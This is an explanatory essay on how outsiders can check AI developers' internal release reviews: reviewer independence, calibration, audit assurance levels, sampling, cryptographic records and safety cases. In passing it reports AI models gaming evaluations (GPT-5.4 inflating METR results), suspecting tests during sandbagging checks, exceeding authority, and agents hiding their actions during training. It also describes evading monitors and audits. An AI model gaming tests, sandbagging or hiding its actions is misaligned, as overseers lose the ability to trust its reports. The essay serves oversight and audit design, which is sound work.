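One refusal is evidence, and more than outsiders had in August, though Jackson is right that it can't guarantee the next. It would be better evidence if OpenAI disclosed whether its Safety Advisory Group had recommended the delay. A panel's success in delaying a launch would probably be a better sign of future delays than an executive's own decision to wait, since the executive might choose differently next time.

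Jackson's point about incentives leads to another condition, that the reviewers have some independence from the people who gain from a release. Outsiders can ask who appoints the reviewers, who can dismiss them, whether they hold shares, and how often senior management has overruled them. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can hardly ask the same of its own staff, and complete detachment would deprive the panel of expertise, because the people who best understand a model are usually the ones who built it. A panel needs only a few members who neither built the model nor profit from its release, as long as the others can't approve it without them.

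Someone should later compare the reviewers' decisions with the outcomes, because an approval rate doesn't show whether the decisions were good. The reviewers in the first example approve 87.5% of proposals. A panel that approved 87.5% at random would have the same rate, but its approvals would give outsiders no information about which proposals were safe. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) analyses the general problem, in which an audience sees how often each message is sent but not the test that produces the messages. It counts a sender as credible only if he couldn't gain by switching to another test that produces the same mix of messages. A developer under pressure to release a particular model could gain from such a switch, by approving that model and refusing a harmless one to keep the approval rate the same. To make the comparison with outcomes possible, reviewers could attach a prediction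 to each approval, such as a 5% chance that anyone will break the main safeguard within three months. After thirty or forty such predictions, an outsider could judge how well the reviewers predict.

Finally, someone has to face consequences for errors. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) cites credit-rating agencies, whose credibility depends largely, though imperfectly, on their fear for their reputations. Reviewers also need to be penalized for both delays and bad approvals. If they are penalized only for delays, they will approve everything, and if they are penalized only for bad approvals, they will refuse everything, so neither verdict would be informative. Outsiders can look at how a developer pays its reviewers, whether it is liable for harm, and what happened to the people responsible for the last bad approval.

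A developer that met only some of these conditions would still deserve some trust, but one condition can't substitute for another. Fixed criteria and independent reviewers are of little use if the reviewers don't see the worst test results.

### What juries and peer reviewers offer instead of reasons

People accept many important decisions from groups that deliberate in private. In common-law countries, jurors in a criminal trial normally give a verdict without reasons, and the law makes it hard to find out later what they said to each other. But the evidence is presented in open court, both sides help to choose or challenge it, and a reporter who sat through the trial can say whether the verdict was surprising. A convicted defendant can appeal, usually by arguing that the judge made a legal mistake. In an internal safety review, both the evidence and the deliberation are private.

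There is also nobody to appeal a wrong approval. The people who know about a panel's decision and care enough to challenge it are mostly the team whose release it refused. The people a wrong approval would harm don't hear about it in time. The closest thing to an appeal on their behalf is the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to require an outside review of a risk report.

Scientific journals and conferences keep reviewers anonymous and their discussions private, but authors usually receive written reasons. At the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, authors had a week to answer their reviews, and the organisers later published the reviews of accepted papers. Readers can also judge the paper for themselves.

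The organisers of that conference tested how much its verdicts depended on who reviewed each paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees that did not know about each other. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. For 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject, so an outsider told only that "the reviewers were unanimous" would have learned much less than she thought. An experiment at the 2014 conference had given similar results, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers.

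Journals don't seem to do better. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two NeurIPS committees would score about 0.34, though that compares whole committees instead of single reviewers. However, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of one German journal, found that reviewers agreed well about acceptance though not about rejection, and argued that the usual kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is. Kappa can be low even when reviewers nearly always agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same.

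Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as the AI judges showed, but disagreement does limit how accurate they can be. If there is a right answer and two committees give opposite ones, exactly one of them is wrong. Committees that disagree on 23% of cases must therefore be wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. This limit may not hold for papers, because their merit is arguably partly a matter of taste, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that no objective measure of it exists. It applies more clearly to whether a model can help an amateur make a virus, which is much less a matter of taste.

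The result most relevant to safety is about ethics. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which meant noticing a problem that nobody had pointed out to them. A safety panel has the same job when it looks for a danger that its framework doesn't list. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If all 23 flags on the first list were justified, the second committee missed 20 of them, or 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because some flags were surely false alarms and the conference had left reviewers unsure what to flag.

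A developer could copy this experiment without revealing anyone's reasoning. It could have a second group repeat some of the judgements within each review without seeing the first group's answers, then publish how often the two groups differed. Too few models come up for approval each year to measure disagreement from release decisions alone, but each review contains many smaller judgements.

Some public bodies disclose their reasoning later or on request. The committee that sets American interest rates meets in private, but it has long named dissenting members, issued minutes a few weeks later and released full transcripts after about five years. Losing parties at many British tribunals can ask for written reasons. A developer could adopt delayed transcripts fairly easily, since most commercial secrets about a model will be worth little in five years, although instructions for a weapon will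 be just as dangerous. Giving reasons on request would be harder because the developer would have to decide who was entitled to ask.

### Harms too rare to leave a track record

Juries and journals decide thousands of cases, and many of their mistakes eventually come to light. For AI catastrophes, a clean record remains weak evidence of sound review for a very long time. Suppose a sound review lets through a catastrophe once in 1,000 releases, and a review that is only a formality does so once in 100. An outsider who initially saw a 30% chance that the review was a formality should still see a 28% chance after ten releases without a catastrophe. Lowering that to 5% would take about 230 clean releases, and by then the models, the reviewers and the rules would all have changed.

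Refusals and smaller failures are only limited evidence of how reliable a review is. OpenAI held back a model that exceeded its authority, but that doesn't show whether the same reviewers would notice that a model could help start a pandemic. According to this objection, outsiders therefore can't treat the review as a test with known error rates. Somebody has to examine the argument itself to see whether the reviewers tested the right thing and whether their conclusion follows from what they found.

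This seems correct, but it doesn't require the reasoning to be public, since a separate reviewer whom the public trusts could read it on everyone's behalf. Anthropic makes this case in its October update. It plans to give outside evaluators deep access, including to material it can't publish, and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic's agreement with METR lets it require narrow redactions but not veto findings about risk, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. In its earlier review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers could see which ones they were taking on trust.

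The public then has to ask the same questions about the outside reviewer that it asked about the internal panel. An outside reviewer does have some advantages, since an evaluator that works for several developers builds a record faster than any one company's panel and loses less when a launch slips. But CNA also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and access varies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. According to Mother Jones, Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and choose which staff the assessors may interview. A trusted reviewer who sees only the arguments the company selects is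 in the same position as a drug regulator who never received the later Vioxx trials.

An outside reviewer also can't correct a mistake that the whole field shares. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, admitted afterwards that they lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing together. If nobody has such methods, an internal panel and an outside reviewer could both read the full argument and approve it for the same bad reason. The outside reviewer can still report that nobody knows how to tell whether the system is safe, which is useful if that is grounds for refusal under the developer's rules.

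## How can an auditor check that a review procedure works as described?

An outsider usually can't tell a genuine safety review from a formality, but an auditor with access to the files often can. Accountants have long checked this kind of procedure for banks and computing companies by comparing what a company says it does with the records of its work.

The panel of five from the earlier example includes two members from outside the team that built the model. Members write their verdicts before conferring, and approval requires four votes.

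### One audit from start to finish

The auditor starts by turning the rules into criteria, which are statements she can test. The rule about written verdicts becomes "the file for every release contains five verdicts, all dated before the panel met". Some promises are too loose to test this way. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, quote Anthropic's framework of that year, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before a decision. The company would comply with that whether or not it consulted anyone, so the researchers suggest that developers instead name the conditions that would oblige them to consult someone.

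Next she settles which models, decisions and months the audit will cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who looks only at the flagship may miss the riskiest one. In the example, she should also ask what counts as a "release", because the developer could avoid the panel by calling a launch a preview.

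The auditor then does a walk-through, following one case from beginning to end and noting who did what. She picks the model released in March and asks who decided that it needed a review, who assembled the file and when the panel members received it. She might learn that the panel's secretary sends out the file with a draft approval attached. No rule forbids this, and she would not have found it by reading the rules, but it undermines the purpose of asking five people for their own opinions.

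That is a flaw in design effectiveness, which is whether a procedure would achieve its purpose if people followed it. The auditor can find others by working through the voting rule. A release needs four of the five votes, so the two outside members can block it only if both object, and even that protection is weak if the head of the product team appoints them both. She could also test the design by giving the panel a file with a serious flaw planted in it. She would learn more about how often the panel misses things from a few such trials than from any amount of reading.

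Operating effectiveness is whether people followed the procedure over a stated period. The auditor can ask the members, watch a meeting, read the files, or repeat part of the work, such as by recalculating a test score from the raw results. Asking takes the least effort, but it also makes the auditor easiest to mislead. People may not follow even a well-designed procedure. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented its risks and its plans for handling incidents but left known security holes open, and suffered a huge data breach in 2017.

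Some files will show that the developer departed from its rule. For example, two verdicts may be dated after the meeting, one because a member was on a flight and the other because a member waited to see how the vote was going. The auditor can't tell the reason from the dates, so for each late verdict they have to find out why it was late, whether the problem recurs, and whether four valid votes remained without it. The developer should have a chance at this stage to correct factual mistakes in the draft report. Brundage and colleagues would record the developer's objections and the auditor's answers where appropriate, so that readers can see what changed between the draft and the final report.

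Finally, the auditor reaches a conclusion, which applies only to the criteria, scope and period of her audit. She should also list what she asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### How sure the auditor claims to be

Auditors can give two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks questions and looks for inconsistencies, then reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the panel had broken its rules. For reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to state that the panel followed its rules in all material respects, though even this is not a guarantee.

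In a press release, "The auditor found no evidence of violations" could describe a thorough search or one afternoon of interviews. Gomez and colleagues argue that an auditor's access limits what she can conclude. Without interviews, incident records and walk-throughs, she can assess how a procedure is designed but not how it operates. If she can't get the evidence she needs, she should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

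Companies such as cloud providers commission SOC 2 reports on their own controls for security and, in some cases, other matters such as privacy and confidentiality. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk, such as requiring two people to approve a change. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found.

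A Type 1 report on the example panel, dated 30 June, could establish that the developer had adopted the rules and appointed five eligible members, but not that the members had ever met. A Type 2 report for the following six months would cover what the panel did with the models it received.

AI developers already obtain SOC 2 reports on their information security, but not on how they decide whether a model is safe to release. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies tend to advertise the certification but show the report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. An outsider who sees the certification advertised should at least ask whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2.

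### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who can't check every case checks a random sample. If the developer breaks a rule in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, she finds the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor finds no deviations in 25 cases, the highest deviation rate that remains reasonably plausible is 11.3%. This upper bound falls to 5% with 59 clean cases and to 1% with about 300, though the true rate may well be zero. If one of the 59 cases is a deviation, the bound rises to 7.8%, and she would need a total of 93 cases with no further deviations to bring it back to 5%.

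Release decisions are too rare for sampling to work well. Suppose the developer made six major ones last year. The auditor can read all six files, and if they are clean, she knows, with no sampling error, that the panel followed its rules each time. But customers want to know about the next release. If she treats the six as a sample of how the developer behaves, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 39%. A developer that broke its rules in 39% of its releases would still have about one chance in twenty of producing six clean files. With a single release, the bound is 95%, which gives her almost no information.

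So auditors should also test the smaller steps that happen often. Before each release, testers record results, colleagues check them, managers grant access to the unreleased model, and somebody is supposed to log any test the team abandoned. A developer might carry out several hundred of these steps in a year, enough for a sample of 59 to be informative. The steps also matter because they determine what the panel sees.

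Small review steps from the same release aren't independent, because a team that is rushing may skip ten of them at once. Suppose an auditor checks ten steps from each of six releases, and deviations within a release have a correlation of 0.2. Her 60 steps then provide about as much information as 21 independent ones (60 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). If she finds no deviations, the 95% upper bound on the deviation rate is about 13%, rather than the 4.9% it would be if all 60 were independent. A sample spread over as many projects and months as possible would be better. She also needs a complete list of steps to sample from, which depends on the developer's records.

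The calculation also assumes that deviations are equally likely in all circumstances, which is probably untrue of the ones outsiders fear most. A panel may follow its rules on fifty quiet days and drop them in the week when a competitor is about to launch. An auditor should therefore add some cases from the weeks of greatest pressure to her random sample. Those cases won't give her a percentage, but it is more reassuring to find that the panel followed its rules under pressure than when it had no reason to break them.

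Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers test a random set of controls for each of a developer's objectives, but they don't say how many times to test each control. An auditor who tested thirty different controls once each would learn roughly what share of them worked, but almost nothing about how reliably any particular one worked.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues think the two traditional strengths of assurance are too coarse for frontier AI, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

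AAL-1, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one AI system. The auditor can send prompts to several versions of the model, see some of its intermediate reasoning and switch off certain safety filters. She also gets an organisation chart, some interviews and company attestations, which are formal statements by the developer that particular facts are true. With this access she can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps in the paperwork, but not differences between the paperwork and what people do. An AAL-1 audit therefore can't establish that the panel of five operates as described, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call it an audit.

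An audit at AAL-2, the moderate assurance level, takes months at least. The auditor gets samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, internal safety cases, and partial access to the inner workings of important systems. She reads release checklists and records of decisions, interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers are using. In the areas she samples, she can detect carelessness, cherry-picked results and departures from policy. She still assumes that those areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her.

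At AAL-3, or high assurance, the auditor and the company work together for several years. The lead auditor may examine anything, has full access to the models and follows major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring and detailed records of computing use should reveal any large training run that the company hasn't disclosed. The auditor's certificate lapses when something important changes, and someone other than the company pays her. She should catch most concealment, but a developer that had tampered with the monitoring might still avoid detection.

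AAL-4 (very high assurance) is for readers who assume the developer will cheat if it can. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test the hardware for tampering and rely on logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

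They recommend AAL-1 as the general minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but guessed that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain.

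Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. They also have much of the practical experience. Even an AAL-2 audit may provide little evidence of a procedure's reliability. The paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion is that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. To assess the procedure in general, the auditor would have to use the same access to sample routine steps over many months.

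### What a developer can choose to commission

The 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues is about a narrower kind of check, a review of whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. It breaks the arrangement into six choices and describes three degrees of ambition for each:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
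| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures, reports and staff interviews | Also walk-throughs, everyday messages, system logs and the models |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn the main promises into a short list of controls | Use a detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and show a summary to governments, industry bodies and business customers | Publish the summary and show those groups the details |
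| Response to failure | No delay to any plans | Delay some plans until a few key areas comply | Delay some plans until a wider set of areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the developer likes | Yearly | Yearly |

The accounting firms appear in every column because they know how to run a review and keep secrets. They know little about frontier AI, so the more expensive versions add people who do. A developer can combine options from different columns, but some combinations make little sense, such as a detailed list of controls for a reviewer who sees only charts and minutes.

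A minimalist review could confirm that the panel of five exists and that the board has heard of it. This would be about as strong as a Type 1 report, or weaker, and the public would learn only that the review took place. Homewood and colleagues see the minimalist version as a starting point, and think the first two columns are within reach for a leading developer's first review. However, a developer could get most of the credit for a thorough audit from a minimalist review, and would then have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

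The developer's main reason for limiting a review is security. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers all kinds of third parties, so it is weak evidence about auditors, but a reviewer who knows how a developer guards its models is an obvious target for spies. They suggest that developers log which files a reviewer opens, keep the most sensitive documents in a monitored room and divide the work so that no one reviewer sees everything. These precautions take time and money, but they still let the auditor see far more than an organisation chart.

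Staff may tidy up before a yearly review because they know when the reviewer is coming. If reviews follow launches and incidents, the same expectation makes staff careful when it matters most. Sampling from the whole year also helps, because work from months earlier is harder to tidy up.

### Auditors on the payroll

A developer can also employ internal auditors, who report to its board rather than to the executives whose work they check. Most large listed companies and banks have such auditors. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer might set up an internal audit team. A chief audit executive would rank the company's risks and propose a plan for the year, which the board would approve. Their illustrative plan includes 100 working days on whether the company's tests would detect a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, another 100 on its safety filters, and 80 on its response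 to incidents.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three layers. Audits of the models check dangerous abilities most directly, but they are expensive and their findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around safeguards. Findings from audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, stay current longer. Audits of governance, meaning who decides what and on what information, are the cheapest and their findings stay current longest, but an auditor may approve an orderly process for overseeing safeguards that don't work. Gomez and colleagues would review the parts that change slowly every year and the riskiest parts more often, use automated monitoring where they can, and keep some capacity for urgent reviews lasting six to eight weeks.

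Internal auditors are well placed to do the sampling that outsiders find hard. They are at the company all year, so they can test small steps as they happen, and they already work inside its security perimeter. They also give the board information that the executives haven't selected. This would matter at Anthropic, for example, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make a decision before the board hears of it.

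The obvious objection to internal audit is that the company is still checking its own work. Brundage and colleagues don't regard internal audit alone as independent enough to provide credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues partly agree and prefer a mixed arrangement, in which the chief audit executive is an employee but brings in outside specialists for the most important reviews. Outsiders would still need some way to learn what the auditors found, because a report that goes only to the board can't reassure anyone else.

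Developers had barely begun to promise any of this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' written commitments and found almost nothing about internal audit. Microsoft got the highest mark, 50%, for stating that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. Google DeepMind got 10%. Because the marks were based on documents, a company with a good internal audit team could have scored badly if it hadn't mentioned the team.

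### Following the rules and making the right decision

An auditor who examines the panel's verdicts, votes and files learns only about procedural compliance, which is whether the panel carried out the required steps. Substantive adequacy is a separate matter of whether the tests could have revealed the danger, whether the safeguards are strong enough and whether the decision was right. The panel could follow every rule and still approve a model that helps people make weapons if nobody tested for that ability.

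In its earlier framework, Anthropic promised a review by an outside party roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 75% for its commitments on outside audit, above OpenAI's 50%, but objected that such a review would not assess how effective its safeguards were. The Emirati company G42 received the top mark, 90%. It had promised yearly outside audits of compliance and had also said it would seek outside experts' advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards.

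There was a reasonable case for Anthropic's limit. Two reviewers who compare the same file with the same rule will probably reach the same answer. No comparable standard exists for judging whether a model is safe enough, and Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

Some procedural promises are easy to keep without making anyone safer. According to GovAI, early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly. A reviewer could confirm both without learning whether any model was dangerous. A review limited to compliance also rewards developers for promising less, because a developer that deletes a demanding rule can no longer be found breaking it. Brundage and colleagues would address this by having auditors apply the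 law and the industry's best practice as well as the company's own policy. That helps only to the extent that those standards are demanding.

Anthropic has since moved towards reviews of substance. Version 3.4 of its policy provides for outside review of the risk reports and sets out how the company chooses reviewers, when they do their work, what access they get and what their reviews should contain. Anthropic's April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such a review. Reviewers must consider whether the evidence supports the company's account of the danger, which the old procedural review left out.

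An expert review of a risk report doesn't replace the older kind of review, which checks whether staff followed the procedure. An expert might agree with every conclusion in the report without checking whether staff logged the tests they abandoned or whether managers followed the rules on access to unreleased models. The two jobs also call for different skills, so an accounting firm could sample the files while an organisation such as METR examined the argument. They would need to share their findings, because an argument that relies on safeguards is much weaker if staff often switched them off.

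## What records make a review procedure auditable?

A review procedure is auditable if it leaves enough reliable records for someone else to check later what happened. An auditor depends on what people wrote down at the time, whether she samples a developer's files or examines its argument for safety. A careful review can still be almost impossible to audit, for example if five people discuss the model on a call and record only "approved".

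### The file for one decision

Suppose the example panel of five approved a model in March, and an auditor opens the file in November.

| What the file should contain | What she can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The version of the safety framework in force | Whether the developer changed a threshold after seeing the results |
| The exact version of the model tested, with its filters and tools | Whether customers got the model that the panel approved |
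| Test settings and raw results | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test |
| Objections, and the answers to them | Whether the panel knew about a problem that the company later called unforeseeable |
| Conditions attached to the approval | Whether the launch stayed within what the panel allowed |
| Who signed, and when | Whether the right people approved the model before the launch |
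| Any exception, and who granted it | Whether anyone authorised a departure from the rules |

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because developers save many checkpoints (copies of a model at successive points in its training) and may keep adjusting the model after the panel has seen it. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so they want every finding to state the conditions under which it lapses. A panel could do the same with an approval, for example by making it void if anyone gives the model live internet access.

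Test settings are easy to leave out of review records. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what outside evaluators should report, and internal records need the same details. These details include the claim the test was meant to support, the computing budget, and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in one set of cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A score from the test with the smaller budget would have been accurate but would have understated the danger.

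The review file has to include test transcripts as well as scores, because an auditor who had only the scores would miss cases where a model gamed a test or suspected it was being tested. GPT-5.4's initial results in METR's tests suggested that it could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that the model had gamed some of the tests. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might get it blocked. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test. None of the comparison samples contained such signs.

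### Proving that nobody changed the file

A complete file is weak evidence in November if the developer could have rewritten it in October. Cryptographers have a cheap remedy, the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The output of SHA-256, a widely used one, is normally written as 64 characters. If someone changes a comma in the file, the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same string. A developer can therefore commit itself to a report without showing it to anyone:

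1. The developer finishes the report and generates a long random number.
2. It joins the two together and computes their hash.
3. Before releasing the model, it publishes the hash and keeps the report and the number private.
4. Months later, it gives an auditor the report and the number.
5. The auditor computes the hash herself and compares it with the published one.

The random number keeps outsiders from working out the result by guessing. If the developer hashed only the words "approved, four votes to one", a journalist could hash every possible result and see which one matched.

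If the report's hash matches the one the developer published, the auditor knows that nobody has altered the report since then, but not whether it was accurate to begin with. A developer could commit to two reports, one favourable and one damning, and later produce whichever suited it, so outsiders should insist on a single numbered commitment for each decision. The developer can also claim to have lost the random number, which an auditor should treat as a refusal of access.

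A review produces thousands of records, and publishing a hash for each would be clumsy. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so the latest hash covers the whole log. Anyone who alters entry 40 changes its hash, so they must also rewrite entry 41 and every entry after it. They can do that in seconds if the only copy is on their own computer. The chain becomes useful when the developer regularly gives the latest hash to someone else, because a rewritten log will no longer match it.

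Checking one entry in a simple hash chain can require working through all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose a developer has eight documents. It hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that last hash, called the root. To prove that document 3 was among the eight, the developer gives the auditor that document and three hashes: one for document 4, one for documents 1 and 2 together, and one for documents 5 to 8. The auditor can rebuild the root from these without seeing the other seven documents. A thousand documents would require ten hashes, and a million would require twenty. This suits a developer that is willing to show an auditor one test record but not the others.

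The developer also needs someone else to vouch for the date. A timestamping service receives a document's hash and signs it together with the time, so the developer can't backdate the document without the service's help. In the 1990s one such company, Surety, began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*. To change it afterwards, a forger would have had to alter the copies of the newspaper held in many libraries.

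### Proving which test ran on which model

Hashes and timestamps protect a record once it exists, while hardware attestation can provide evidence that a test took place as described. Some processors hold a secret signing key and have an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or change. The chip hashes the test program as it loads. The program then hashes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs the test. The chip then signs a statement containing both hashes, the result and a fresh random number from the auditor. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old statement. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

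An outsider who trusts the chip's attestation knows that a specific test ran on a specific model and gave the reported result. The attestation doesn't show whether the test was any good, or whether the developer ran it twenty times and submitted the best run. The outsider would also need attestation from the servers that answer customers to know that those servers run the same model.

The chip is harder to trust when the developer keeps it in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that spies on the traffic between processor and memory using equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from some fully updated machines, and a developer with such a key could forge the chip's signed statement.

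Attested testing has reached the prototype stage. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran standard tests on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware. Their design is meant for a model's owner and an auditor who don't trust each other. Brundage and colleagues asked governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research and pilots needed to make their two highest assurance levels achievable.

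Developers themselves describe simpler measures. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from 28 September 2026, recommends tamper-proof storage for transcripts of what AI agents do during training, partly to make it harder for the agents to hide what they did. One option is write-once storage, which lets people add files but not alter or delete them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage probably guards better against a model or a careless employee than against the company that holds the account. The guidelines also don't establish whether OpenAI already stores transcripts this way. Some of the underlying records do exist, since Mowshowitz reports that the company agreed in November to give Apollo Research training checkpoints and records of interventions in training. No leading developer appears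 to have announced that it publishes hashes of its safety reviews, although the technique is decades old and costs almost nothing.

### Records that nobody made

None of this cryptography helps if staff never write down an unfavorable result. Numbering each test when it is scheduled, before anyone knows the result, helps a little, because an auditor who finds tests 31 and 33 in the file can ask about test 32. But staff can get around this by trying a test informally and numbering it only once they like the result.

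Informal tests still use computers, though, and the software that schedules jobs on a developer's machines normally logs them. To find tests missing from the review file, an auditor needs to start from this log and look for each test job in the file. Starting from the file and looking for matching jobs in the log can confirm that the recorded tests took place, but it can't reveal a missing record. If the log lists 2,000 test jobs and 20 have no record in the file, an auditor who picks 200 jobs at random has an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

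An auditor can also check approvals by starting from the deployment logs, which record when each model went live, and looking for a signature dated before each launch. Using the computing log to find hidden tests is less reliable when the tests are small, because they are easy to mislabel as ordinary research and use too little computing to stand out beside a training run. It also assumes that the people who might hide a test don't control the log.

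Neither log records a doubt that someone raised only in conversation. To find it, the auditor has to interview people, preferably one at a time, and ask which tests they expected to see in the file and which they proposed but nobody ran. She may not be free to publish their answers. For instance, Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

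### An argument that outsiders can inspect

Even with perfect logs, an auditor might not know why the panel thought the records showed that a model was safe. A safety case supplies that argument. Its writers start with a main claim, such as that employees can use a model without unacceptable risk, and divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases in safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A reader can test every step of the argument without learning which reviewer doubted it, which suits a company that wants to keep its deliberations private.

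In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but the company describes that as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, the guidelines also call for:

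- dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine before a run that it has gone wrong and explain how;
- approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist;
- an account of the risk that remains.

Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to refuse approval isn't concentrated at one level of management. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later decisions to let employees or customers use a model. By 18 November, however, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

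Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders could look for flaws in its argument. According to that argument, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Tests indicate that it lacks at least one of these, so it can't cause severe harm that way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, found a weak step in DeepMind's argument despite having little contact with the company. The argument assumes that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and labels its support for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in DeepMind's paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees.

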